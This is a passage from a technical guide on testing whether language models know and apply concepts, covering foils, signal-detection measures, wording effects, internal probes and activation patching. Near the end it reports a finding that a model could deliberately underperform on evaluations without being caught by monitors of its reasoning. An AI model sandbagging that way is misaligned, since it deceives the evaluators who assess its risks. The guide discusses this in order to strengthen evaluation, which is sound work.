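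The follow-up question "How might regression to the mean explain both changes?" also assumes that the concept exists and applies. An evaluator can ask the same question with an invented name, such as "Tellmann drift", after checking that nobody uses it. A model that makes up a mechanism for Tellmann drift would probably have produced some explanation for any name. If it explains the luck in the September scores as often under the invented name as under the real one, then being told that a named effect was at work was enough, and the real name didn't help.

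### True and falsified definitions

Foils can also be wrong descriptions of real concepts. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and used a program to make a false version of each, either by deleting a phrase or by replacing words with related ones. For instance, the definition of an ontology changed from a structure of "terms" describing a domain of "knowledge" to a structure of "relation" describing a domain of "aspects".

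They expected models to accept nearly all the true definitions and to miss many of the false ones, but found the opposite. They don't report d′ and c, but both follow from the acceptance rates:

| Model | Accepted true definitions (%) | Accepted false definitions (%) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.2 | 3.9 | 1.33 | +1.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.8 | 5.6 | 1.28 | +0.95 |
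| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.6 | 37.0 | 0.99 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 32.9 | 10.4 | 0.82 | +0.85 |
| GPT-5.2 without reasoning | 16.3 | 3.8 | 0.79 | +1.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.2 | 7.9 | 0.65 | +1.09 |

Five of the six models rejected around 90 per cent or more of the false definitions, but mostly because they rejected nearly every definition. A test with only false definitions would have made this look like expertise. Ejaz and colleagues call this tendency a rejection bias and contrast it with the ability to tell true definitions from false ones. The positive values of d′ suggest that the models had some of that ability as well as the bias.

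The two versions of GPT-5.2 performed almost identically on the false definitions, but the version with reasoning accepted twice as many true ones. An evaluation that used only false definitions would have missed this difference.

It is harder to say which model did best. Opus 4.6 has the highest average accuracy, at 69 per cent against 65 for GPT-5.2 with reasoning, but GPT-5.2 has the highest d′. The rankings differ because the two models have very different biases. Comparing their d′ values therefore relies heavily on the assumption that familiarity follows two normal curves of equal width, which nobody has checked for these models.

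Opus 4.6's written explanations show that it was lenient. Ejaz and colleagues read 50 of its explanations for accepting a false definition, and in 62 per cent of them the model had noticed the flaw. Many of these flaws were minor. For example, one false definition of "demand paging" leaves out only the words "to main storage" from a description of pages being transferred from auxiliary storage when needed. Opus 4.6 rejected 83 per cent of the false definitions with replaced words but only 48 per cent of those with a missing phrase.

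The prompt printed in the paper may explain some of the rejections, because it contains the definition but not the term. For instance, one definition describes a variable that sets a neural network's structure and training. Nobody can say whether that is correct without knowing that it is meant to define "hyperparameter". An evaluator testing a concept should include the term when asking whether a definition fits it.

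### Suggesting a wrong concept in the follow-up

The same method works for a follow-up question that suggests an explanation, such as "Could regression to the mean explain both changes?" A "yes" is weak evidence that the model knows the concept unless the model also rejects a wrong concept suggested in the same words.

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) offers a template. For each of 1,929 trivia questions, GPT-4o wrote three foils that differed in how plausible they were. Applied to the tutored pupils, the set might be:

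| Concept in the question | Role |
|---|---|
| Regression to the mean | Right answer |
| Practice effect (people do better on a test they have taken before) | Hard foil |
| Grade inflation | Easy foil |
| Doppler effect | Unrelated foil |

A model that accepts the Doppler effect as an explanation will accept any explanation it is offered. The hard foil is the most useful of the three because, to reject it, a model has to use the facts that the December test was a different test and that the best readers' scores fell.

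Regression to the mean itself is an even better foil when the story is changed so that the school picks its pupils at random. This follow-up uses the same kind of control as the car-wash questions, where the constraint is removed. Because the suggested term is the same in both stories, a bias toward famous terms can't explain a difference between the model's answers.

If model A had accepted the right concept in 90 of 100 stories and a wrong one in 60, and model B had accepted the right one in 70 and a wrong one in 20, their d′ and c would be the same as before. But a "yes" from B would be much better evidence that the concept is right than a "yes" from A. B would say "yes" 3.5 times as often when the concept is right as when it is wrong (70/20), and A only 1.5 times as often (90/60).

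Evaluators can't assume that models lean towards agreeing. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) found that chat models of the time tended to agree with any statement in a questionnaire, even when two statements contradicted each other. But *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models leaned towards "no" in English, whether "no" meant agreeing or disagreeing.

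Small changes of wording also matter. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, put 20 personal decisions to 106 models, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow. Each model answered about both options, so its own preference between them cancelled out. These are the average rates of agreement for one set of wordings:

| Wording | Agreement (%) |
|---|---|
| Is Luna the better choice? | 48 |
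| Luna is the better choice, right? | 41 |
| Luna is the better choice, maybe? | 68 |

Stating a preference first ("I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?") raised agreement by an average of 24 percentage points over the neutral question. Agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models. Many newer models agreed less when the user added "right?", while some older ones agreed more.

The apparent effect of "right?" also depended on which neutral question it was compared with. When the neutral version was "Should I go with Luna?", 71 per cent of answers were "yes", and "right?" lowered agreement by 17 points. When the neutral version listed both names, only 31 per cent were "yes", and "right?" lowered agreement by 1.4 points. An evaluator can avoid this problem by changing only the concept in the sentence. Parikh's items have no correct answer, so the study can't show whether "right?" changes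 how well a model tells correct suggestions from incorrect ones.

The reason given for a wrong suggestion also affects how much it disrupts a model. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) tested three ways of justifying a wrong answer to a probability problem, and the most disruptive was a mistaken solution that another model had produced. For the reading scores, the evaluator could collect wrong explanations from models that failed the name-free question and give them to the model under test.

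Agreement can also reflect a lack of knowledge. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found that models gave way to a suggested answer more often when their own unprompted answer had been wrong. A model that can't work out whether a practice effect fits the story has little basis for an answer except the suggestion. The evaluator should therefore report how often the model accepted wrong concepts separately for the stories it had explained correctly and those it hadn't.

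An evaluator can't measure a model's bias toward "yes" or "no" on one test and use that figure to correct its results on every other test. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a study of when models decide to act, found that 18 of 21 models said "yes" less often than the stated rule called for, and nearly all kept this tendency when the researchers rephrased the question. But a model's bias in that test didn't predict its bias on three of four other benchmarks. So the foils need to be in the same format as the questions whose results they correct.

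### Fabricated twins for ratings

Ratings and opinions have no right answer, so they can't be scored as hits and false alarms. Lee and colleagues used foils to study these too. Companies sometimes have a model play survey respondents, and Lee and colleagues wanted to know whether a model could answer as someone who has never heard of a product.

They gave each of 178 obscure real items a fabricated twin that looked similar, such as "Psyllyer humb" for psyllium husk, a food supplement. The real items included supplements, food additives, household chemicals and companies, and each had either a good or a bad record. Five models then rated the items from 1 to 7 while playing different people. These are the average ratings for the 88 items with a good record and their twins, from the part of the study where the model gave its rating first and then said whether the person knew the item:

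| Person the model played | Item | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Someone with little knowledge of the field | Fabricated twin | 3.37 |
| Someone with little knowledge of the field | Real item | 3.89 |
| An expert | Real item | 5.51 |

The 0.52-point gap between the first two rows includes cases where the person might have known the item. In the main test, the prompt stated that the person had never heard of it. The real items still scored 0.32 points above their twins (95 per cent interval 0.24 to 0.41), and the gap was positive for all five models. Yet when two of the models were given the same statement and asked whether the person knew the item, neither claimed to know it in any of 96 answers. The statement changed what the models said about knowing the items, but did not make them rate the items as if they were unknown.

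For items with a bad record, the average gap was close to zero because two opposite results offset each other. When the question asked directly about the hazard, such as how safe a chemical was to use at home, the real items scored 0.36 points below their twins. When the question was less directly about the hazard, such as one about buying from a company, they scored 0.44 points above, possibly because a real company seems a safer choice than a made-up name. Lee and colleagues chose this grouping after seeing the results, so it needs a new test.

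The gaps may not come entirely from stored knowledge. When the models had no role to play, they rated the made-up twins of good items 0.79 points above the made-up twins of bad ones, so the names must have suggested what kind of thing they were. Lee and colleagues also had no ratings from people who really didn't know the items, and those people might prefer the real names too.

### Crossing wording with style

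To find out how much of a failure on a name-free question comes from answer style, an evaluator can vary the question's wording and the requested style independently. The question either names regression to the mean or doesn't, and it ends with one of three style instructions. The evaluator tests each of the six combinations in new conversations. The table shows invented results for one model, as the percentage of answers that explain the mechanism.

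| Instruction | Name-free | Named | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in one sentence. | 20 | 85 | 65 |
| Explain fully. | 50 | 90 | 40 |
| List everything that could matter. | 80 | 95 | 15 |

The main effect of wording is the difference between the column averages, 90 − 50 = 40 points. The main effect of style, from the shortest instruction to the list, is the difference between the row averages, 87.5 − 52.5 = 35 points. Neither describes this model well, because the effect of naming the concept depends on the style. Naming it adds 65 points under the shortest instruction but only 15 under the list, an interaction of 65 − 15 = 50 points. Brevity may therefore cause much of the model's failure in one-sentence answers.

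If the name-free results were instead 20, 22 and 25 per cent, with the named ones unchanged, allowing longer answers would hardly help, and the model would seem to need the name itself. If both columns rose by 30 points from top to bottom, short answers would be leaving out the explanation whether or not the question named the concept.

The named results in the table have little room to rise, which can create an interaction by itself. One way to check for this is to compare odds. From the first row to the last, the odds of a name-free success rise 16-fold, from 0.25 to 4, while the odds of a named success rise about 3.4-fold, from 5.7 to 19. The interaction remains but looks smaller.

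The 80 per cent in the last row may also come from a model that lists everything. To check, the evaluator gives the same instructions with the version of the story in which the school picks pupils by lot, and counts how often the model wrongly attributes the gain to unlucky first scores. If it does so in 10 per cent of its lists, d′ is 2.12, and the model clearly distinguishes the two stories. If it does so in 70 per cent, d′ is only 0.32. Suppose the rate is 70 per cent for lists but 15 per cent with "Explain fully", where d′ would be 1.04. Asking for a list would then have raised the success rate by 30 points but made the model worse at recognising when the concept applies.

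With 30 stories in two versions, six combinations and ten answers for each, the design takes 3,600 answers. The uncertainty depends mainly on the number of stories, because answers about the same story tend to be alike. Lee and colleagues collected 145,560 ratings but calculated their uncertainty intervals from the items, which were 88 pairs for the main result. Graders must apply the same standard to all six combinations, since some graders favour technical terms or longer answers.

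Research on people has used this kind of design before. When Paulhus and colleagues warned some participants that some items on the questionnaire named things that didn't exist, those participants claimed to know less. In another test, 76 students first answered honestly, then claimed to know more when trying to make the best possible impression, even though all of them knew that some items were made up. Paulhus and Harms found that the knowledge score still predicted cognitive ability after a warning. An instruction can thus change how people answer while leaving a usable measure of what they know.

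Asking a language model for a list of causes requests a longer answer, but it also hints that the obvious cause isn't the only one. Writing the longer answer can also lead the model to a concept it would not have reached in one sentence. To tell whether the model left out a concept or failed to recall it, the evaluator can ask for a full answer first and then have the model shorten it to one sentence. If the concept is explained in the full answer but missing from the short one, the model recalled it and left it out.

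### Habits that training teaches

Even this design can't fully separate style from knowledge, because training may also teach a model the habit of not mentioning a concept. After a model learns to continue text, post-training turns it into an assistant. If the people who rated its answers preferred encouraging replies, the model may have learned not to bring up luck when a teacher reports good results.

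Parikh tested four series of open models at different stages of training. In all four, post-training increased agreement with a preference the user stated.

Post-training can also change d′, the part of the score meant to be independent of answer style. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six open models before and after post-training on judging whether a person or an AI had written a German text, and found that d′ fell by 0.34 on average. On a different task, judging whether statements containing a negation were true, post-training greatly improved several models that had done poorly. A small amount of training can be enough. When Laubrock added about 2,000 correctly labelled examples from news articles to 20,000 ordinary training conversations, one model became better at judging newspaper and textbook passages but began to rate chat messages by people as more likely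 to be AI-written than those by an AI.

A low d′ can therefore come from training that changed how a model answers a particular kind of question, and a model that omits luck may have learned to omit it only in certain situations. The evaluator can look for this by comparing how often answers mention luck with how often they mention another consideration that matters about as much, such as whether the tutored pupils also got extra help at home. If one-sentence answers omit both equally often, brevity is enough to explain the omissions. If they mention the help at home but not luck, the omission is specific to the concept. The model may then have learned to avoid the subject or may have trouble recalling it, and its answers alone may not show which.

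## Looking inside the model for knowledge it does not state

When a model credits the tutors and never mentions luck, an evaluator who can run the model on their own computer can also examine its activations. These might show that the model represented the role of luck but left it out of its answer. Few companies give outsiders this kind of access to their leading models, so most of the research uses small open models.

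### Training a probe

In a typical open model with 8 billion parameters, the activations for one token at one layer are a list of about 4,000 numbers. A probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant. To train the probe, the evaluator runs the model on texts with known labels, saves the activations, and adjusts w and b, without changing the model, until the probabilities fit the labels. The evaluator then checks whether the probe labels new texts correctly.

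As with the probe for the car-wash questions, a probe that separates stories about a school's lowest scorers from stories about pupils picked by lot may only be detecting the word "lot". Testing the probe on stories that describe the selection in different words would help, but a success would still show only that the activations contain the information.

A model may contain information that does not affect its answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers between 2016 and 2019 used probes to catalogue what activations contain, including syntactic categories and sentence length. It advises caution in drawing conclusions from the presence of such information.

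### Copying a state from one run into another

Activation patching tests whether a model's internal state affects its answer. The evaluator runs the model on one text and saves its activations at a chosen layer and token. They then run it on a second text, replace the activations at the matching place with the saved ones, and let the model finish.

For example, the evaluator could save a state from the story about the lowest scorers and copy it into a run on the story about pupils picked by lot. If the model then becomes more likely to attribute the gain to luck, something in the copied state influences its answer. Because any disturbance might change an answer, the evaluator also needs a control that copies a state from an unrelated text.

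Probing and patching can give opposite results. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image models that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the activations for the objects changed the model's answer, even though probes could read little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately, but patching no longer changed the answer. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar mismatch with a probe trained to detect truthfulness in a language model. The features most closely aligned with the probe were not necessarily the ones that caused the model's behaviour.

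### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used a probe to measure whether models hold more factual knowledge than they express. They define knowledge by ranking. For each question, they collect right and wrong answers, give each a score, and pair every right answer with every wrong one:

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs

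An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, while an internal score can also use its activations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of questions if its average K over those questions is higher with an internal score than with any external score, by more than chance would explain.

One of their examples is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. These are the scores from Gemma 2 9B for six candidate answers:

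| Candidate | Right? | Probability of writing it | Probability of judging it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **Pairs ranked correctly** | | **3 of 8** | **5 of 8** | **8 of 8** |

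Two right and four wrong answers make eight pairs. When answers are scored by the model's probability of writing them, "Volvo" scores above every wrong answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" scores above none, so K is 3/8, or 0.375. When the model judges each candidate instead, "Volvo Buses" scores above three wrong answers and ties with "BMW Group", which doesn't count as a win, while "Volvo" scores above two, so K is 0.625. A third external score, which adjusts the writing probability for the answer's length, ranks two pairs correctly. The probe ranks all eight correctly, so on this question the internal score's K is 1, which is 0.375 higher than the best external K.

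The probe gave even "Volvo Buses" a probability below 0.5, so it would have rejected all six candidates if used as a yes-or-no classifier with the usual cut-off. Ranking the candidates avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on a cut-off.

### Answers that rank first but never appear

The full study covered about 1,700 questions and three models (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B). Each question was about a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a book's author or a musician's record label. Gekhman and colleagues chose these relations because the answers are hard to guess and easy to grade.

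Each model answered every question once with greedy decoding and 1,000 times by sampling at temperature 1. A judge model compared these answers with the reference answer, which the researchers added to the candidates if the model had not produced it.

The researchers trained the probe on 2,000 other questions, after removing any that overlapped with the test facts. For each question, they gave the probe a right and a wrong answer from the same model. They used only questions the model had answered correctly. Otherwise, most right answers would have come from questions the model could answer and most wrong ones from questions it couldn't, and the probe might have learned to tell familiar questions from unfamiliar ones.

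The probe ranked answers better than all three external scores for every model and kind of question. On average, its K was 40 per cent higher than the best external K (for example, 0.70 instead of 0.50). The relative gap was 57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama.

The best external score was always the probability that the model would judge a candidate correct. This is a yes-or-no recognition test that uses the model's probabilities instead of its printed answers. Llama's gap was small, so asking it to check the candidates revealed most of what the probe could find.

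For 56 per cent of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. For 9 per cent of all questions, the probe ranked the right answer, which had been added to the candidates, above every wrong one, even though the model had never produced it. When an answer never appears in 1,000 samples, the 95 per cent upper limit on the chance of producing it is about 0.3 per cent per sample. Such cases made up 7.2 per cent of questions under a stricter count, which also required the model to assign the right answer a probability below 1 per cent. A probe that had only learned how likely the model was to write an answer would have ranked these answers near the bottom, so it couldn't have produced this result.

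Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 samples raised accuracy only from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent. If the right answer had always been among the candidates, accuracy would have been 32.0 per cent.

Gekhman and colleagues tested only part of their definition. It treats knowledge as an average over all wordings of a question, but they used one wording per question to save computation. It also requires hidden knowledge to exceed every possible external score, and they tried three. They read the activations after giving the model both the question and a candidate answer, so the 9 per cent is closer to recognition than to recall. It doesn't show that the right answer was present inside the model before anyone supplied it.

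### From a description to a name

Cárdenas Piepereit tested three models, Qwen2-0.5B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Phi-3-mini, looking for the answer after each model had read a description of an object but before it had read the name. Each of the 200 objects had a new description and a paraphrase, both written by AI agents, and 177 also had a dictionary definition. This gave nine combinations of model and description type to test.

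| Measure | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Compares the state after the description with the state after the object's name and after ten other names | Best layer scored 0.73 to 0.91 |
| Read-out | Inserts the state into a separate prompt and checks which name the model favours | Best layer scored 0.29 to 0.35 |
| Patching | Copies the state into a prompt with no real description and checks whether the name becomes more probable | Name became more probable in every combination |

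The scores in the first two rows are averages, with 1 counted when the right name ranks first, 1/2 when it ranks second, and so on. Random guessing among 11 names would give 0.27. Cárdenas Piepereit decided in advance to count a combination as support if patching worked and at least one of the other two measures agreed at a nearby layer. All nine combinations passed because similarity agreed with patching in each one.

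Later checks weakened the patching result. The main version copied the activations for every word of the description, which is close to giving the model the description. Halfway through the layers, copying these activations typically made the name at least several hundred times as probable as copying those from an unrelated description. When the comparison was a description of a similar object, the name was only 2 to 47 times as probable, depending on the combination. Much of the larger effect therefore came from information about the general kind of object.

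Copying only the last token before the name was a stricter test. For the newly written descriptions, copying it halfway through the layers raised the name's probability no more than copying the same token from a similar object's description. Copying it three quarters of the way through made the name about twice as probable in the two smaller models and about 70 times as probable in Phi-3. So information specific to the name seems to reach that position in the later layers.

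The study also compared objects the models had named with similar objects they had matched to the right description but failed to name. In all three models, copying the description's activations helped less for the unnamed objects, but the similarity scores did not differ significantly between the two groups. Each model had only 15 to 34 matched pairs.

A further test compared each model's internal states for a description and its paraphrase, to see whether they were similar even when the model failed to name the concept. In Phi-3, they were about as similar when naming failed as when it succeeded. In SmolLM2, they seemed less similar when naming failed, but further checks did not confirm the difference. Qwen had too few pairs to draw a conclusion. The models may therefore have part of the information needed for a name they don't produce, but the study can't establish how often this happens.

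### Knowing that a problem has no solution and saying so

A model might also recognise something and then write as if it hadn't. Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026) studied this in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, using 313 solvable mathematics problems and 1,102 unsolvable variants that lacked a necessary fact or contradicted themselves. Models often invent solutions to unsolvable problems like these.

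The researchers trained two probes on each of seven models, using activations from the models' written solutions. The "knowledge" probe predicted whether the problem was solvable. The "verbalization" probe predicted whether the model treated it as solvable, as judged by another model. On new problems, the knowledge probes scored 0.66 to 0.87 and the verbalization probes 0.83 to 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two probes in each model used different but overlapping information. Their weight vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.26 to 0.65, where 1 means the same direction.

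Hinting in the prompt that a problem might be unsolvable made the models invent fewer solutions. With the stronger of two general hints, the verbalization probe's classification changed for 39 to 64 per cent of the unsolvable problems, and the knowledge probe's changed for 15 to 30 per cent. Xiros and colleagues conclude that hints mainly change what models say about solvability and have less effect on their underlying knowledge.

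This conclusion depends on what the first probe measures. Its labels recorded each problem's true status, which is only a proxy for what the model knows. Each problem kept the same label under every prompt, and the training data combined all the prompts, so training pushed the probe to ignore the hints. The verbalization probe's labels changed whenever the model's response did, so part of the difference between the two probes may come from the labels.

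For the stories about tutored pupils, a similar pair of probes could predict whether luck explains the gain and whether the model's answer mentions luck. If the first probe detected luck in stories where the answer left it out, patching could test whether that information can influence the explanation. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, Dingeto (2026) also tried internal readings on models that deliberately withhold answers.

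### Whether the state survives a new wording

In *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model's activations could help predict which correct answers stay correct when the question is reworded. They tested 16 open models on 4,411 factual and mathematical questions, changing each question's wording, format, context or language to produce 76,766 variants.

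For each variant, they recorded the model's state just before it began to answer. They removed shifts that affected all items alike, such as the general effect of switching to another language, and measured how far each item's state still moved from its original position. Dividing this by the typical distance between different items of the same kind gives d, and the stability score is then:

stability = 1 / (1 + d)

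A state that doesn't move scores 1. One that moves as far as the typical distance to a different item scores 0.5.

Among questions that a model had answered correctly in their original form, those with more stable internal states were more likely to be answered correctly as variants. Qwen2.5-7B answered 83.8 per cent of the variants correctly for its more stable questions and 66.3 per cent for its less stable ones. Shi and colleagues excluded the kind of variant they were testing when they calculated stability, so the score could not simply reflect the same questions. The link could still arise because common facts have both more stable states and more robust answers.

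Larger and more accurate models were not always more stable. Between the 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, average accuracy rose from 78 to 81 per cent while stability fell from 0.545 to 0.480. In mathematics, Gemma 3 1B had a stability of 0.684 but answered only 2 per cent of the problems correctly, while the larger Qwen model had a stability of 0.565 and answered 76 per cent correctly. A model can therefore have a consistent internal state for a problem it can't solve, so stability is useful mainly for comparing items that the same model gets right.

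### Could the probe supply the knowledge itself?

A probe is trained on labels that the evaluator provides, so it may succeed because of information in those labels. If its training data included the Volvo question, for instance, a high score for "Volvo Buses" would be little evidence that Gemma knows the answer. Keeping the test facts out of training, as Gekhman and colleagues did, deals with this version of the objection, because a probe trained on other products has no obvious way to encode the maker of the B58.

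But a probe can also learn what correct answers usually look like. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) had models write conclusions to logical arguments and trained probes to predict which were correct. A classifier using only ten features of the text, such as its length and whether it seemed complete, did as well as the probes or better. With carefully judged labels, it scored 0.95 to 0.97 for a model with 4 billion parameters, compared with 0.82 to 0.84 for the probe. When the models failed, they tended to write fragments, which can be recognized from the text alone.

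Villuri and colleagues then designed a task in which the answer's appearance did not reveal whether it was correct. A model read an argument's premises and a proposed conclusion, then answered "yes" or "no" to whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the other half each differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning. The researchers tested the probe only on logical structures absent from its training data.

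On Qwen3-0.6B, the probe scored 0.96. Without the premises, a probe still scored 0.82, because many of the altered conclusions were implausible on their own. When the alteration only swapped the roles of two things in a sentence, removing the premises lowered the score from 0.92 to 0.59. So the probe did pick up information about whether the conclusion followed, but the overall 0.96 overstates how much. An evaluator can run the same check on the tutoring story by removing the sentence about how the school chose its pupils.

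A probe may also detect something other than truth. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) concludes that internal states mainly reveal whether a model is drawing on stored knowledge. Methods that read these states had trouble detecting wrong answers that came from the same recall process as right ones. "BMW" may be such an answer, since BMW makes an engine called the B58.

### Could a better prompt have brought it out?

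Even if the knowledge belongs to the model, it may not be deeply hidden. Qwen3-0.6B answered "yes" to all 1,200 of Villuri and colleagues' questions, so it got exactly half right. But it gave "yes" a larger lead over "no" when the conclusion was valid. Ranking the conclusions by this lead scored 0.89, so most of what the probe found was already in the output probabilities.

In signal detection terms, the model had good sensitivity but an extreme bias towards "yes". Moving the threshold raised its accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent. Giving it four worked examples had almost the same effect, and letting it reason at length raised accuracy to 90 per cent. For the versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the probe scored only about 0.01 higher than the output probabilities.

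The gap between the probe and the output probabilities was larger on another task, which asked whether an ant would end up at a given position on a grid. With two or three moves, the probe scored 0.70 and the output probabilities 0.59. With four to six moves, both were close to chance, and Villuri and colleagues found little evidence that the model had worked out the answer.

A bias towards "yes" can't explain the 40 per cent gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, because it would add the same amount to every candidate's score and leave the ranking unchanged. Their result is therefore stronger evidence of knowledge that the output probabilities don't reveal. But they prompted the models to return only a name. Letting the models reason in writing might have closed some of the gap, since it helped models recall stored facts in the study by Calderon and colleagues.

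## What a capability evaluation can conclude from the results

Suppose a model leaves luck out of most answers about the tutored pupils, explains it well after a hint, and picks it from a list of four explanations. "The model knows regression to the mean" would be a poor summary, because readers could take it to mean at least three different things.

| Claim | Evidence that supports it | Purpose |
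|---|---|---|
| The model can supply the knowledge under some prompt | A confirmed success that guessing, agreement or a leak can't explain | Setting a ceiling on risk |
| The model usually supplies it | A high success rate across wordings and samples | Judging reliability |
| The model supplies it to a user who lacks the vocabulary | A high success rate on name-free questions | Judging help to a novice |

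A risk ceiling estimates the most harm a model could help someone do. A determined user can try many prompts and keep the best answer, so one good answer in 50 attempts counts. Failures are evidence of low risk only if the evaluator tried about as hard as such a user would. Reliability depends on the success rate, because a teacher who asks once doesn't benefit from an answer the model would have given to a different wording. A model that handles every question that names "regression to the mean" may still be no help to a teacher who has never heard of the concept and so can't name it.

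A risk assessment also needs to consider novices if the worry is misuse by untrained people. Single questions can understate what novices would learn from the model, because a novice may pick up a term from one answer and use it in the next question. Single questions can also overstate it, because a novice may not notice a wrong answer. Trials with people avoid both problems. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with language models outperformed novices who had only the internet, and even experts. The tasks were done on computers, so the result doesn't show what the same people could do in a laboratory.

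### From a pattern of results to a conclusion

In the table below, a pass on the cued answer means the model did clearly better with the cue than on a matched retry. "Accepted" under foils means the model often agrees with wrong concepts, or blames luck even when the school picked its pupils by lottery.

| Open answer | Cued answer | Recognition | Foils | Use on a case | Conclusion | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
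| Pass | Pass | Pass | Rejected | Pass | The model supplies and applies the concept without its name, in stories like these | New stories and wordings |
| Fail | Pass | Pass | Rejected | Fail | The concept is available, but someone has to bring it out | Ask for a full answer, in case brevity hid it |
| Fail | Fail | Pass | Rejected | Fail | The model can tell the right explanation from wrong ones, but hasn't produced it | Name the concept and ask for an explanation |
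| Pass | Pass | Pass | Rejected | Fail | The model can explain the concept but doesn't act on it | State the constraint, or use a hint ladder |
| Fail | Fail | Fail | Rejected | Pass | The model may use the concept without explaining it, or may have chosen correctly for another reason | More pairs of cases with and without the constraint |
| Pass | Pass | Pass | Accepted | Either | The model can produce the explanation, but may not know when it applies | More twin stories, with a request for reasons |
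| Fail | Fail | Pass | Accepted | Either | The apparent recognition may be only agreement | A forced choice on each story and its twin |
| Fail | Fail | Fail | Rejected | Fail | The tests found no sign of the concept, which doesn't prove that the model lacks it | More wordings, more samples and written reasoning |

The evaluator should read the foil column first, because a model that accepts wrong concepts can pass the other tests without knowing when the right one applies. The results are also rates, so before testing, the evaluator has to decide what rate counts as a pass.

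Refusals don't belong in any of these rows. They show that the model or a filter withheld an answer, and the next step is to test a version that doesn't refuse. A model could also fail on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model could deliberately underperform undetected by the systems that monitored its written reasoning. The tests pushed the model to evade its monitors, so they are weak evidence that it would do so unprompted. Still, when the stakes are high, a low score from such a model is not enough to rule out the ability.

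### Two models and the tutored pupils

Here are invented results for two models on 100 stories about pupils with low scores and 100 matched versions in which the school picks pupils by lottery.

| Result | Model C (%) | Model D (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Explains luck in the name-free story | 15 | 55 |
| Wrongly blames luck in the twin | 2 | 40 |
| Explains luck on a matched retry | 17 | 56 |
| Explains luck after a hint about how the school chose the pupils | 70 | 60 |
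| Wrongly blames luck in the twin after the same hint | 5 | 48 |
| Accepts regression to the mean when the evaluator suggests it | 88 | 92 |
| Accepts a practice effect when the evaluator suggests it | 10 | 75 |
| Says that crediting the tutors with the whole gain is "too high" | 60 | 95 |
| Says that it is "about right" in the twin | 90 | 20 |

D scores far higher than C on the open answers, but it also blames luck in 40 per cent of the stories where luck is the wrong explanation, so its d′ is only 0.38, compared with 1.02 for C. C's success rate is 53 percentage points higher with the hint than with the retry, while D's is only four points higher. In the last two rows, if the answers to each story and its twin are independent, C gets both right about 54 per cent of the time and D about 19 per cent.

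Model C clearly has the concept available, so anyone setting a risk ceiling for a more dangerous subject should assume the model can use knowledge like this. But a teacher who asks once has only about a one-in-seven chance of getting an answer that mentions luck. An evaluator should next ask C for full answers, to see whether it leaves luck out for brevity.

D would mention luck to more teachers, but it would also tell many teachers that the gain was luck when their tutoring had worked. It can produce the explanation, so it would be wrong to say it lacks the knowledge, but these results don't show that it can reliably judge when the explanation applies. D's reasons for its answers to the twin stories would show whether it overlooks how the school chose the pupils or doesn't understand why that matters.

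### One question in many wordings

C's 15 per cent could mean that C always explains luck in 15 of the stories and never in the rest, or that it occasionally does so in all of them. Rephrasing the question would help a teacher only in the second case.

*Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, October 2026) gives a way to tell these cases apart. It defines the accessibility of a question as the share of equivalent wordings that a model answers correctly. A question is "reliable" if the model gets every tested wording right, "absent" if it gets none right, and "brittle" otherwise. The distribution of these shares across a benchmark is the model's accessibility profile.

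If A is the accessibility of one question, two averages over all the questions describe what happens when someone tries k wordings:

Access@k = average of 1 − (1 − A)^k

Reliable@k = average of A^k

Access@k is the chance that a model answers at least one of k wordings of a question correctly, and Reliable@k is the chance that it answers all k correctly. Suppose one model correctly answers every wording of half the questions and no wording of the others, while a second correctly answers half the wordings of every question. Both average 50 per cent. With five wordings of each question drawn at random, the first model scores 50 per cent on both measures, and the second scores about 97 per cent on Access@5 and 3 per cent on Reliable@5.

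The study covered more than twenty models and six benchmarks, with a median of 7 to 10 wordings per question, depending on the benchmark. A model wrote the paraphrases, and other models checked that the meaning was unchanged. People agreed with those checks on 97 to 98 per cent of 1,072 pairs. These are the results for the median model:

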